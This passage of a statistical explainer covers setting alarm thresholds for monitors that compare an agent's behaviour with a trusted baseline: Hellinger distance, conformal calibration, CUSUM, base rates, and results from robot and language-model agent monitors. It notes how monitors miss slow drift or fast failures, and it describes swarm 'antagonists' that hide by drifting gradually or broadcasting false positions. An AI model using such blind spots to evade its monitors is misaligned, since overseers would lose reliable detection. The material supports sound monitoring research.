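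The table shows two of the competitors. LSTM-VAE is a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal readings and flags those it reconstructs badly. Incr-VAE, Azzalini's new method, turns each unfinished run into a point and checks whether that point lies near the points of runs known to be normal. The false positive rate is the share of time before the anomaly during which the detector raised an alarm.

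| | Boat (simulated) | Office robot | Home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, hidden Markov model | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.073 |
| False positive rate, LSTM-VAE | 0 | 0.191 | 0.084 |
| False positive rate, Incr-VAE | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 |
| Average delay in seconds, hidden Markov model | 3.5 | 8.4 | 46.2 |
| Average delay in seconds, LSTM-VAE | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average delay in seconds, Incr-VAE | 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

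The hidden Markov model detector was roughly average among the six, except on the home robot, where it was by far the slowest. Azzalini attributes this delay to runs in which the robot moved at the wrong speed, an error the detector can catch only if speed is an explicit input. He also used a window of 10 readings instead of 50, which makes the distance noisier and may have contributed to the false alarms.

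Incr-VAE did best on every measure in the table, but it needs more training data than the hidden Markov model, which can learn from a single normal run. Incr-VAE learned from as few as six unlabelled runs, plus one labelled example of each kind of normal behaviour.

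## How is the alarm threshold set?

Operators usually score normal runs by their distance from the baseline and set the alarm threshold above most of those scores. When the scores come from counts of actions, a standard statistical formula gives a starting value. Researchers have also tuned thresholds on labelled mistakes, chosen them by judgement, or let them adjust during operation. With any of these methods, someone must still decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional anomaly caught.

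### Sampling noise

Even when nothing is wrong, sampling noise makes an agent's action frequencies differ from its true probabilities. Ditzler and Polikar (2011) point out in *Hellinger Distance Based Drift Detection for Nonstationary Environments* that when batches of data come from an unchanging source, the Hellinger distance stays roughly constant but above zero.

The size of this noise follows from the definition of H². Suppose the baseline probabilities *qᵢ* are known exactly, and the agent makes *n* independent decisions that follow them, with observed frequencies *pᵢ*. When the two are close, √pᵢ − √qᵢ is approximately (pᵢ − qᵢ) / (2√qᵢ), so

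8nH² = 4n Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ≈ n Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ

The expression on the right is Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which is commonly used to test whether counts fit a set of probabilities. The one on the left is the Freeman–Tukey statistic, which *Consistency of various φ-divergence statistics* derives from the Hellinger distance. *Bounds for the chi-square approximation of the power divergence family of statistics* (Gaunt, 2022) gives the standard result that with *k* possible actions, both statistics approach a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom as *n* grows. That distribution describes the sum of *k* − 1 squared standard normal variables and has mean *k* − 1, so a healthy agent's H² averages about (*k* − 1)/(8*n*).

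For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the operator looks up the value that the chi-squared distribution exceeds 5% of the time and divides it by 8*n*. With five actions that value is 9.49, so the H² threshold is 0.037 for 32 decisions and 0.0059 for 200. The same calculation gives these thresholds for other cases:

| Possible actions | 32 decisions | 50 decisions | 200 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
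| 3 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.0037 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.0059 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.042 | 0.0106 | 0.0021 |

A detector that reports the unsquared distance needs the square roots of these values, such as 0.19 instead of 0.037.

If the baseline is estimated from a record of *m* normal decisions, it is noisy too, and the threshold must be multiplied by 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the number of decisions in the window. With 200 decisions in the window and 2,000 in the record, this makes little difference (0.0065 instead of 0.0059). With 200 in each, the threshold doubles to 0.0119, and without the correction the average false alarm rate would be 31% instead of 5%. Every window is compared with the same record, so if that record happens to be unrepresentative, all the windows look too far from normal.

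A similar formula works for sensor readings, with the number of estimated means and spreads in place of *k* − 1. For seven sensors with independent readings, that number is 14, and the 5% threshold is about 0.059 for 50 readings. Azzalini and colleagues report that a constant threshold was enough for their boat, but their detector keeps only the readings from the most common mode, and the number of these varies between windows. With 20 readings left, the threshold would have to be about 0.15. A constant threshold therefore tends to produce more false alarms when the boat is changing direction and its readings are split between modes.

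### When the formula fails

The formula is least reliable for rare actions. It assumes that each action contributes about 1 to the average of 8nH². An action expected five times in a window contributes about 1.1, but one expected once contributes about 1.8, which can make the threshold too low. An action with an expected count of 0.01 contributes only 0.07, which can make the threshold too high. For example, if four of an agent's five actions have a probability of 1% each and each window contains 100 decisions, a threshold meant to raise false alarms in 5% of windows would raise them in more than 20%.

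SOWISO's *Chi-square Goodness of Fit Test*, a page from a statistics course, gives the common rule for Pearson's statistic that every category should have an expected count of at least 5, and suggests merging categories that fall short. Gaunt cites simulations of a range of related statistics, not including Freeman–Tukey, in which as few as ten observations were enough for up to six equally likely categories. The Freeman–Tukey statistic also needs more data when there are many possible actions. If all the actions are equally likely, the number of decisions has to grow faster than the square of the number of actions for the approximation to hold, while for Pearson's statistic it only has to grow faster than the number of actions. Merging rare actions avoids some of these problems, but it can hide the actions an operator most wants to see.

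The formula does not apply to an action with a baseline probability of 0. Each time the agent takes such an action, 8nH² rises by 4, whatever the length of the window, so three occurrences are enough to pass the five-action threshold of 9.49. Waiting for three is too lenient if the trusted policy never takes the action. But if the zero comes from a record of normal runs, an alarm at the first occurrence may be too strict, because an action missing from 1,000 normal decisions could still have a probability of about 0.3% and would then appear in 14% of 50-decision windows. A separate rule for new actions therefore makes sense.

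Dependence between decisions causes even more false alarms. A robot that has chosen a speed often keeps it for a while. If an agent holds each choice for five steps, 200 recorded decisions contain only 40 independent ones. The threshold should then be 0.030, and a threshold of 0.0059 would set off an alarm on about 75% of healthy windows. The agent's surroundings also affect which actions it takes. A window from a day of heavy traffic will contain more braking than average, even if the policy has not changed.

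### Simulation and the bootstrap

If the baseline is a trusted policy with known probabilities, a simulation can replace the formula. A program draws 10,000 artificial windows from the policy, calculates H² for each and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. This handles rare actions correctly. Perkins, Tygert and Ward (2012) recommend using computers to calculate significance in this kind of test in *An introduction to how χ2 and classical exact tests often wildly misreport*. They note that the raw values of such distances are "seldom humanly interpretable", but this hardly matters when a program can calculate how unusual each one is.

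An operator who has only a record of normal behaviour can instead use the *bootstrap*, which draws the artificial windows from that record. The program picks stretches of consecutive decisions at random, joins them into a window of the right length and measures its distance from the baseline. After many repetitions, it takes the 95th percentile of these distances as the threshold. The stretches must last longer than the agent's habits, because drawing single decisions would break up the runs of repeated actions and give a threshold almost as wrong as the formula's. If the baseline comes from the same record, the program should redraw the baseline too, so that the threshold allows for noise in both the baseline and the window.

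The bootstrap draws only on the record, so an action that never occurs in the record will never occur in an artificial window. A record of 1,000 decisions also contains only 20 separate windows of 50, so the 95th percentile depends largely on the one or two strangest windows.

Even with a correctly calculated threshold, the Hellinger distance may be less sensitive than other tests. Perkins and colleagues found that tests based on the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences in probability, often do better by at least a factor of ten when the expected distribution is far from uniform. *Testing the significance of assuming homogeneity in contingency-tables/cross-tabulations* (Tygert, 2012) lists the Freeman–Tukey or Hellinger distance among the statistics that the Euclidean distance often outperforms. When there are many rare actions, their combined noise in the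 Hellinger distance can hide a shift between two common ones. The Euclidean distance gives rare actions little weight, which helps it detect such shifts but makes it a poor choice for an operator who mainly worries about new actions.

### How many decisions does detection take?

Even the best threshold cannot separate two policies on too little data. Suppose an observer knows both the normal and the anomalous probabilities and has to decide which of them produced *n* independent decisions. The best possible test picks whichever explanation makes the decisions more likely. Its false-alarm rate and miss rate then add up to the sum, over all possible sequences, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so this sum is at most the affinity of the two sequences. Affinities multiply across independent decisions, which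 gives

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≤ (1 − H²)ⁿ

For the robot with four speeds, H² was 0.067, so after 50 decisions the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at most 0.933⁵⁰, or about 3%. The bound is not tight. The anomalous robot uses its new top speed for one decision in ten, and the normal robot never uses it. An alarm that goes off the first time the robot uses that speed would therefore never be false, and it would miss the anomaly with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

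To guarantee that the false-alarm and miss rates total at most 5%, the best test needs 44 decisions when H² is 0.067, 299 when it is 0.01 and about 3,000 when it is 0.001. Halving the distance H roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed.

The best test depends on what the anomaly looks like, which isn't known in advance, so a real monitor cannot use it. Suppose the monitor instead compares H² with the 5% threshold. The agent has five actions, none of them rare, and its true H² from the baseline is 0.01. By the usual approximation, the monitor would detect the change about 21% of the time with 32 decisions and 91% with 200.

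### Thresholds from labelled mistakes

Mazzi and colleagues set the threshold for Tiger by trying 100 values between 0 and 0.5 and choosing the one with the best F1 score. The resulting thresholds were 0.061, 0.064 and 0.045 for the planners with *c* set to 85, 65 and 40. They apply to the unsquared distance, H, between beliefs. Sampling noise hardly affects H because the planner stored its belief in 32,768 particles. If the particles are independent, their noise amounts to an H of only about 0.002. The threshold mainly has to allow for the imprecision of the expert's rule.

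According to the paper, the experimenters trained on 5 logs and tested on 45, but they also calculated the F1 scores on the test set and kept the best. They apparently chose the threshold using the same logs on which they reported the results, which inflates the detector's reported performance. The inflation is probably small in Tiger, where the scores fall into well-separated groups and any threshold in the first gap would give almost the same results. It could be considerable on a problem without such gaps.

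This method also needs labels, which are hardest to get where a monitor would be most useful. Mazzi and colleagues had no labels for the robot with three speeds, so they set the threshold to 0.1 after looking at the scores of the unexpected decisions. Any value from 0.042 to 0.138 would have flagged the same four decisions. The choice therefore looks safe for this log, but a score in the next log may well fall within that range, where the exact threshold would matter.

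Another drawback of the F1 score is that it gives false alarms and misses equal weight. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 score therefore means counting an unnecessary check as equally bad as an overlooked collision. The score also depends on how common anomalies are in the labelled data. If they are rarer in operation, the same threshold will produce more false alarms for each correct one.

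### Thresholds from normal runs

As a rule of thumb for comparing whole runs, Azzalini and colleagues suggest setting the threshold three standard deviations above the average distance between normal runs. The distance for the boat's anomalous day was 69 standard deviations above the average for the nine normal days. If day 2, with a distance of 0.0112, was typical, the standard deviation was about 0.003 and the threshold about 0.02.

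A threshold three standard deviations above the average causes more false alarms than it would if the distances followed a bell curve, where only 0.13% of values lie that high. Distances cannot fall below 0 but are occasionally large, so their distribution has a longer tail on the right. When 8nH² follows the chi-squared distribution for five actions, 1.4% of healthy windows lie above the threshold, about ten times as many. Estimating the threshold from only nine normal days also raises the rate. Even if the distances did follow a bell curve, a tenth normal day would exceed such a threshold about 1% of the time. For a distribution of any shape with a known average and standard deviation, the rate is at most 10%.

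An expert can also set the threshold by deciding how much change is acceptable. Azzalini and colleagues advise a threshold below 1/3 to catch a complete change in one of three equally common modes. The boat also had three modes, but a threshold of 0.3 would have missed its clearly anomalous day, which scored 0.2424. Complete changes are rare, and it is hard to guess what distance a serious but partial fault will produce.

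*Conformal calibration* sets the threshold without assuming a shape for the distribution. The operator scores *m* normal windows that were not used to build the baseline, then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the threshold is the score at position 0.95 × (*m* + 1), rounded up. With 99 windows, this is the 95th smallest score. A new normal window's score is equally likely to fall at any position among the others, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

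With the threshold at the highest score among the normal windows, a 5% false alarm rate requires at least 19 normal windows, and a 1% rate requires at least 99. The boat's nine normal days allow a rate no lower than 10%. An ordinary tenth day would have a one in ten chance of scoring highest, as the anomalous day did. The anomalous day is convincing because its score was so far from the others, but this method uses only the rank of the scores and ignores the size of the gap.

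Zhang et al. (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use conformal methods in MDX, a detector for unusual states. For each action, MDX learns the distribution of states in which the agent normally takes it, then measures how far a new state lies from the average, relative to the normal spread. An earlier version, *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), assumed that each distribution was a bell curve and took its threshold from the chi-squared distribution. The conformal version drops that assumption. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) applies conformal methods to the errors of a neural network trained to predict how the environment normally responds to the agent's actions. The Hellinger distance could replace either score, because conformal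 calibration uses only the order of the scores.

The guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have collected. With 99 windows and a target of 5%, the actual false alarm rate for any one set will typically be between 3% and 7%. The guarantee also requires new normal windows to resemble the calibration windows, so it fails if the agent moves to a new building or the windows overlap heavily. It covers only false alarms, so a threshold can meet the 5% target and still miss every anomaly.

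### Thresholds that adapt

Ditzler and Polikar designed their method for data that change over time, such as the interests of a person browsing the web. It turns each batch of data into histograms and, for each feature, calculates the unsquared Hellinger distance between the batch and a baseline (without the factor of ½, so the maximum is 1.414). It then averages these distances over the features and tests how much the average has changed since the previous batch. The method raises an alarm when the size of this change exceeds the average change since the last alarm by a chosen number of standard deviations. After an alarm, the new batch becomes the baseline. Otherwise, the method adds the batch to the existing baseline.

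Updating the baseline suits a program that has to keep its predictions current, but it is risky for monitoring an agent. If the agent's behaviour drifts slowly, the baseline absorbs each small change, and the method may never raise an alarm. If the behaviour changes suddenly, there will probably be one alarm before the new behaviour counts as normal. For example, a car that began stopping on the ramp would set off the detector once, and the detector would then expect it to stop there. A sudden return to normal can also cause an alarm, because the method ignores the direction of the change. An operator who wants to know whether an agent still behaves like a trusted policy should keep the baseline fixed and adapt only the threshold, or have a person approve each new baseline.

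Ditzler and Polikar also offer a version based on the *t*-statistic, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of batches. This measures the uncertainty of an average, but the detector tests a single new change. With 25 earlier changes and a 95% confidence level, the threshold is only about 0.4 standard deviations above the average. If the changes follow a bell curve centred on 0, roughly 30% of ordinary ones would exceed it. The version with a fixed number of standard deviations doesn't have this problem.

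The open-source library Menelaus includes the method and stores the distance for each feature, so users can see which features changed. For an agent, this could show whether its speed or its heading set off the alarm.

### Does a bounded score help?

The Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 1, so both ends of the scale have a known meaning and one extreme score can't dominate an average. Mazzi and colleagues and Azzalini and colleagues both argue that these limits make it easier to choose a meaningful threshold, but they don't show where normal behaviour ends. With five actions and 32 decisions, a healthy agent has a 5% chance of an H² above 0.037. With 200 decisions, the chance is less than one in a billion, so a score that was weak evidence of a change becomes overwhelming evidence.

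Any score is easy to bound. Dividing a positive score *s* by 1 + *s* puts it between 0 and 1, so the boat's negative log-likelihood of 1,000 becomes 0.999. The scores stay in the same order, so the detector raises the same alarms if the threshold is converted the same way. An operator who doesn't know whether 1,000 is worrying won't know whether 0.999 is either. Converting scores into standard deviations or false-alarm rates is more useful, because it compares them with normal behaviour.

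### The costs of mistakes

Azzalini and colleagues say that the threshold should depend on the application. It should be high enough to avoid most false alarms if people have to check every alarm and checking is expensive. If a robot could hurt someone, the threshold should be low enough to catch every anomaly, even if that causes some false alarms.

An example with invented costs shows how far this can move the threshold. An agent with five actions produces 10,000 windows of 200 independent decisions each. Its behaviour is anomalous in ten of these windows, with a true H² of 0.01. A false alarm costs one unit, the price of a review, and a miss costs 20, 100 or 1,000 units. The last three columns show the expected total cost for each of these miss costs.

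| False-alarm rate | H² threshold | Miss rate | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0049 | 5% | 1,009 | 1,047 | 1,478 |
| 5% | 0.0059 | 9% | 517 | 588 | 1,381 |
| 1% | 0.0083 | 23% | 145 | 325 | 2,355 |
| 0.1% | 0.0115 | 47% | 105 | 483 | 4,740 |

If missing an anomaly is as bad as having to do 20 reviews, the highest of these four thresholds is best, even though it misses almost half of the anomalies. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews, the conventional 5% threshold is best, although it raises about 500 false alarms to catch nine anomalies. The frequency of anomalies matters as much as the harm from missing one. If anomalies were ten times as common and each miss were a tenth as bad, the choice would be practically the same.

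In general, an alarm is worthwhile when the score is more likely under anomalous than under normal behaviour by at least the factor

(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (normal windows / anomalous windows)

With a miss cost of 1,000, this factor is 0.001 × 999, or about 1. With a miss cost of 20, it is about 50, so the evidence has to be much stronger. To use this formula, the operator needs some idea of how anomalies score, but usually has few or no examples.

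With a single threshold, all anomalies also count as equally serious. If one action is much more dangerous than the others, such as driving at top speed near people, the operator can give it a separate alarm and use the distance threshold for the rest.

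## What do false alarms look like over long runs?

False alarms add up over long runs and tend to come in bursts. A detector that watches an agent all day makes thousands of comparisons, so it can interrupt most runs even if each decision has only a tiny chance of triggering a false alarm. Because anomalies are rare, even an accurate detector may raise far more false alarms than true ones.

### Many steps and few anomalies

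If the false-alarm rate at each step is *r* and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.1% per step, 24% of healthy 270-step traffic rollouts would set off an alarm, and at 1%, 93% would. Limiting false alarms to 5% of healthy rollouts would require a rate of about 0.019% per step.

For an agent that never stops, a false alarm is practically certain eventually. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) therefore lists the *average run length*, the average time until a false alarm, as a measure of performance alongside the average delay in detecting a real change. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% per step, the average run length is 1,000 steps, or about 17 minutes for a robot that makes one decision per second.

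The rarity of anomalies is a separate problem. Suppose one action in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million actions, 100 are anomalous and the detector catches 95 of them, but it also flags 9,999 normal ones. Only about one alarm in 100 is correct. Perfect recall would add only five correct alarms, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make nearly half of the alarms correct. Isolation forest has low precision on Tiger for the same reason.

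Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through this problem for computer security. He imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day, including 20 affected by two break-ins. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be right. He took studies of power stations and paper mills to suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still doesn't clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

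Alarms from a detector that classifies whole policies may be correct much more often. If one policy in ten is bad and the recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, 91% of the alarms are correct.

### Bursts of alarms

In Azzalini and colleagues' boat detector, a single outlying reading stays in the sliding window for 50 steps and can keep the score above the threshold for most of them, so the operator may see dozens of alarms for one reading.

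Overlap between windows doesn't change the average share of windows that raise a false alarm, but it makes the alarms come in bursts. Suppose 1% of healthy windows raise an alarm and each burst lasts 20 windows on average. A run of 270 windows then averages 2.7 false alarms but only about 0.135 bursts. Roughly 13% of runs contain any false alarms, and usually many, compared with 93% of runs if the windows were independent.

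Counting alarms as separate pieces of evidence is risky because false alarms can come in bursts. If healthy windows were independent and 1% of them raised an alarm, the probability of 30 alarms in 1,000 windows would be less than one in a million. But a single long burst could easily produce that many.

Correlated decisions and changes in the surroundings have a similar effect. Suppose a delivery robot sets off false alarms on 10% of its steps in the rain and none in dry weather. If it rains one day in 100, the long-run false alarm rate is 0.1%. An operator who calibrated the detector in a dry week would have seen no false alarms, then would get hundreds on a rainy day.

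One remedy is to record the highest score in each healthy run and set the threshold near the top of those maxima. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) and *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) both use this method to monitor language-model agents. The maximum already reflects any dependence between steps, so only the runs have to be independent. But this needs a lot of runs. With the settings in *E-valuator*, guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 5% per run requires at least 116 successful runs just to set the threshold.

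### Antagonists in a robot swarm

*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) compares three ways to judge a robot by a sequence of moves. In the simulations, 3 to 20 robots spread out to monitor an area. Every three seconds, each robot broadcasts its position and heads for the centre of the region that is closer to it than to any other robot. An antagonist is meant to occupy one particular spot alone. It only has to move there, because the normal robots make room for it as they do for each other.

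The antagonists used five strategies. In one, the antagonist drove straight to the spot. In another, it behaved normally at first and then moved towards the spot in small steps. In two more, one aggressive and one subtle, it followed the normal rule but gave extra weight to places near the spot. In the last, it broadcast false positions until it had arrived, so the other robots saw only one sudden jump.

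The detector never saw an antagonist during training. A neural network learned from 37,249 moves in 350 simulated normal runs to estimate how likely each move was, given the positions of the other robots and the edges of the area. Wenger and colleagues then tried these rules:

- Flag a robot after one move whose likelihood is below a threshold.
- Count the moves below the threshold, and flag the robot if the binomial distribution makes that count improbable.
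- Average the logarithm of the likelihood over all the robot's moves so far, and flag the robot if the average is too low.

The one-move rule caught antagonists but flagged too many normal robots. If 5% of normal moves fall below the threshold and moves are independent, 92% of normal robots will make at least one such move in 50, the longest run allowed. Under the counting rule, a robot would need six unlikely moves out of 50 to be flagged. The change reduced false alarms, but not to the 5% target. One likely reason is that the binomial distribution assumes independent moves, while a robot in an awkward corner may make several poorly predicted moves in a row.

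The published counting formula would also raise false alarms in longer runs, because it uses the probability of exactly the observed number of unlikely moves instead of the probability of at least that many. If each move has a 5% chance of being unlikely, the probability of no unlikely moves in 59 is 4.8%, so the formula would flag a robot that made none.

Averaging the log-likelihood worked best. In tests with 1,000 simulated runs per type, it caught at least 80% of each type of antagonist and flagged fewer than 5% of normal robots. A nearly impossible move has a very low log-likelihood, so this rule can catch the robot that jumps, which the counting rule records as just one unlikely move. But later normal moves can pull the average back up. The averaging rule caught 88.3% of the aggressive antagonists that followed a modified normal rule, or 96.1% excluding those that failed to reach their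 goal.

Detection was slightly worse in 206 runs with real robots. The test area was smaller, which made the jumps smaller, and the averaging rule sometimes missed them. The one-move rule did very well on these jumps.

Normal robots outnumbered antagonists by more than 50 to 1 in the evaluation. At that ratio, only about a quarter of the alarms from a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would be correct. The ratio seems to come from comparing one type of antagonist with the normal robots from all the test runs, because no swarm had more than 20 robots. With one antagonist in a swarm of 20, the same detector would raise 0.8 correct alarms and 0.95 false ones on average.

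### A false alarm for whom?

These calculations assume that every alarm is either true or false. In practice, the answer can depend on who receives it.

| Cause of the alarm | Did the policy change? | False alarm for | Useful alarm for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A home robot takes a detour because the person is elsewhere | No | The family, because the robot did its job | An engineer who checks unusual paths |
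| A window misleads a factory robot's laser scanner | No | Someone checking only the decision rule | Anyone responsible for safety |
| The robot gets a different mix of tasks | No | Someone checking the policy | A manager planning the robot's work |
| Engineers install an update | Yes | The engineers, who expected a change | An operator who was not told |

For the factory robot, Castellini and colleagues split the Hellinger distance into a part for each sensor. The parts for the left and central laser readings rose first, followed about two seconds later by the right laser, and two seconds after that by the robot's position. This order suggested that the sensors were the cause. The operators then suggested that a curtain had covered a window during the normal runs but not during the test. The robot probably responded sensibly to readings that misrepresented the room, but the alarm was still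 useful because the robot was driving towards the window.

An update to the agents can make a monitor's old baseline useless. Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents running one language model, then applied it to agents running another on matching tasks. The monitor flagged 75% of the healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. After recalibration on the new model, the AUROC was 0.885. The first alarm after an update can confirm that something changed, but the operator learns very little from later ones until the monitor has a new baseline.

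An alarm can also have a cause outside the agent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that a deployed system's behaviour may shift because of its prompts, tools or retrieved documents, as well as the model itself. An operator could therefore use a log of updates and tasks to sort alarms, though this would not improve the detector's score.

### Comparing like with like

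A detector can avoid many of these alarms by comparing behaviour only within the same state or task. Suppose a hospital robot drives fast in 80% of its decisions in corridors and 10% in wards, and drives slowly otherwise. In the baseline, it makes half its decisions in each place, so it drives fast 45% of the time. If it later makes 80% of its decisions in wards, it drives fast only 24% of the time. H² is then 0.025, about ten times the 5% threshold for 200 independent decisions, even though the robot's policy hasn't changed. Separate comparisons for corridors and wards would give a distance of 0, apart from sampling noise.

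Comparing corridors and wards separately delays detection. Only one decision in five now comes from a corridor, so the robot has to make 1,000 decisions before the detector has 200 from corridors. Each comparison also adds another chance of a false alarm, so both thresholds have to be stricter. And if the robot chooses its own deliveries, the operator may need to know about its new preference for wards, which separate comparisons would hide.

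The baseline also has to record the right context. The home robot's two detours set off alarms even with a separate baseline for each room, probably because the one run it was learned from could hardly include every place the person might be.

### Adding up evidence

A sequential test keeps a running total of the evidence, so the operator can check it after every step without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm.

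Suppose a trusted policy turns left with a probability of 0.6, goes straight with 0.3 and turns right with 0.1. The operator is worried about a fault that would change these probabilities to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The test starts with a value of 1. After each move, it multiplies this value by the move's probability under the fault divided by its normal probability. A left turn halves the value, going straight leaves it unchanged and a right turn quadruples it.

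If the policy is normal, the average multiplier is 0.6 × ½ + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, as in a fair bet. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A normal policy therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering an alarm set at 20, however long the run lasts. In general, an alarm set at 1/α keeps the false-alarm probability at or below α, no matter when the auditor stops. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies this rule to audits of AI models.

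The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, uses the same ratios but resets the value to 1 whenever it falls below that. (Most descriptions add logarithms and reset to 0, which is equivalent.) Here are both tests on a robot that is faulty from the start, with L, S and R for left, straight and right:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
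| Move | L | S | L | R | L | R | S | R | R | L | R | R |
| Without resets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| CUSUM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |

Without resets, the test raises an alarm at step 9, when the value passes 20. The CUSUM, with a threshold of 1,000, raises an alarm at step 12. It needs a higher threshold because its resets keep giving it new chances to raise a false alarm. A threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 steps before a false alarm, but it doesn't limit the chance of ever having one.

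The resets matter when the fault begins late. After 100 normal steps, the value without resets is typically about one in a trillion. Once the fault begins, the value doubles about every two steps, so it takes roughly 90 steps to reach 20. The CUSUM takes about 20 steps to reach 1,000, however long the robot has behaved normally. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a study of radio signals, gives the same reason for resetting.

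Neither test needs independent decisions if the baseline gives the correct probabilities for each state, because the average multiplier is then 1 at every step, whatever happened before. This is an advantage over windows of action counts. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) built similar tests in *E-detectors* for cases where the observer doesn't know the full distribution. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) adds one for a system that switches between two states, such as a robot that tends to keep driving or keep standing still.

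Errors in the baseline weaken the guarantee. If a healthy robot actually turns left 55% of the time and right 15%, the limit on its chance of ever setting off the alarm at 20 rises from 5% to about 18%. The test can also miss faults other than the suspected one. In this example, a robot that only went straight would never set off the alarm, because going straight is equally likely with and without the suspected fault. Averaging the values from tests for several faults reduces this problem but slows detection a little.

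A detector could also use the squared Hellinger distance, H², in a CUSUM, which is a running sum of deviations. With five common actions and 50 independent decisions per window, a healthy agent's H² averages about 0.010. The detector could subtract 0.015 from the H² of each new, non-overlapping window and add the result to the sum, resetting it to 0 whenever it becomes negative. If the agent's true H² rises to 0.01, the windows will average about 0.020 and the sum will grow by about 0.005 per window. It would reach a threshold of 0.04 after about eight windows, or 400 decisions. A test on a single window would usually miss this change, because 0.020 is below the 5% threshold of 0.024.

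*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a CUSUM for groups of agents, with a threshold that adjusts itself to produce alarms at a chosen long-run rate. The published formula has the wrong sign, so it raises the threshold after every step without an alarm and lowers it after an alarm. Even with the sign corrected, an agent that misbehaved permanently would eventually cause no more alarms than a healthy one.

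### The price in delay

In the robot example, raising the CUSUM's threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 makes false alarms about a hundred times rarer but increases the average delay only from about 20 steps to 33. This favorable tradeoff depends on knowing the probabilities before and after the change.

Real monitors often do worse. *KAISEN* (2026) tested alarms for models that predict patients' risk of disease. In a small test with six runs at each of three thresholds, the monitor detected four of the six changes at every threshold. The highest threshold produced no false alarms, but its average detection delay was 5.25 windows, compared with 1.25 at the lowest. In the larger test, each window covered 1,200 patients, so a delay of a few windows could affect thousands of people.

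Accumulating evidence across steps can still be faster than judging each step separately. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point where a language model begins to make things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a learned version of CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) to detect the cases it caught, while a detector that scored each token separately took 31.

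Sadhuka and colleagues tested sequential alarms on language-model agents that answer questions and solve mathematical problems. A second model scores each step, and the detector estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one. On one set of questions, with a false-alarm target of 40%, a version of the 1/α rule had a false-alarm rate of 41%, probably because the ratios were only estimates. A threshold based on the maximum ratio in each successful run lowered the rate to 31%, but the detector then caught 78% of failures instead of 84%. An operator would rarely accept a 40% target, but stopping attempts that seem likely to fail can save computing time even if some of them would have succeeded.

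Two other tests on language models were less encouraging. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarms for one model and applied them unchanged to two others. A CUSUM caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simple threshold on a different score caught 11 and 16, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations. Dubey's monitor, which uses a CUSUM of prediction errors, flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%) in one test, although its usual target was 5%.

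Many agents also fail too quickly for evidence to accumulate. In 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced faults, Dubey's monitor caught 40 percentage points more failures than a detector without memory when at least nine steps remained after the fault began, but only 9 points more when three or fewer remained. In a separate collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first error. With a false-alarm target of 5%, the monitor caught fewer than 5% of those failures.

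## Does a larger distance mean worse behaviour?

A larger distance is only loosely related to worse behaviour. If two policies produce almost the same rollouts, their average results must also be close, so a small enough distance rules out serious harm on average. A large distance is harder to interpret, because a disaster, a harmless habit and an improvement can all produce one. The usual method of averaging the distance over steps can even give a disaster a lower score than a harmless habit.

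### A crash and a smoother ride

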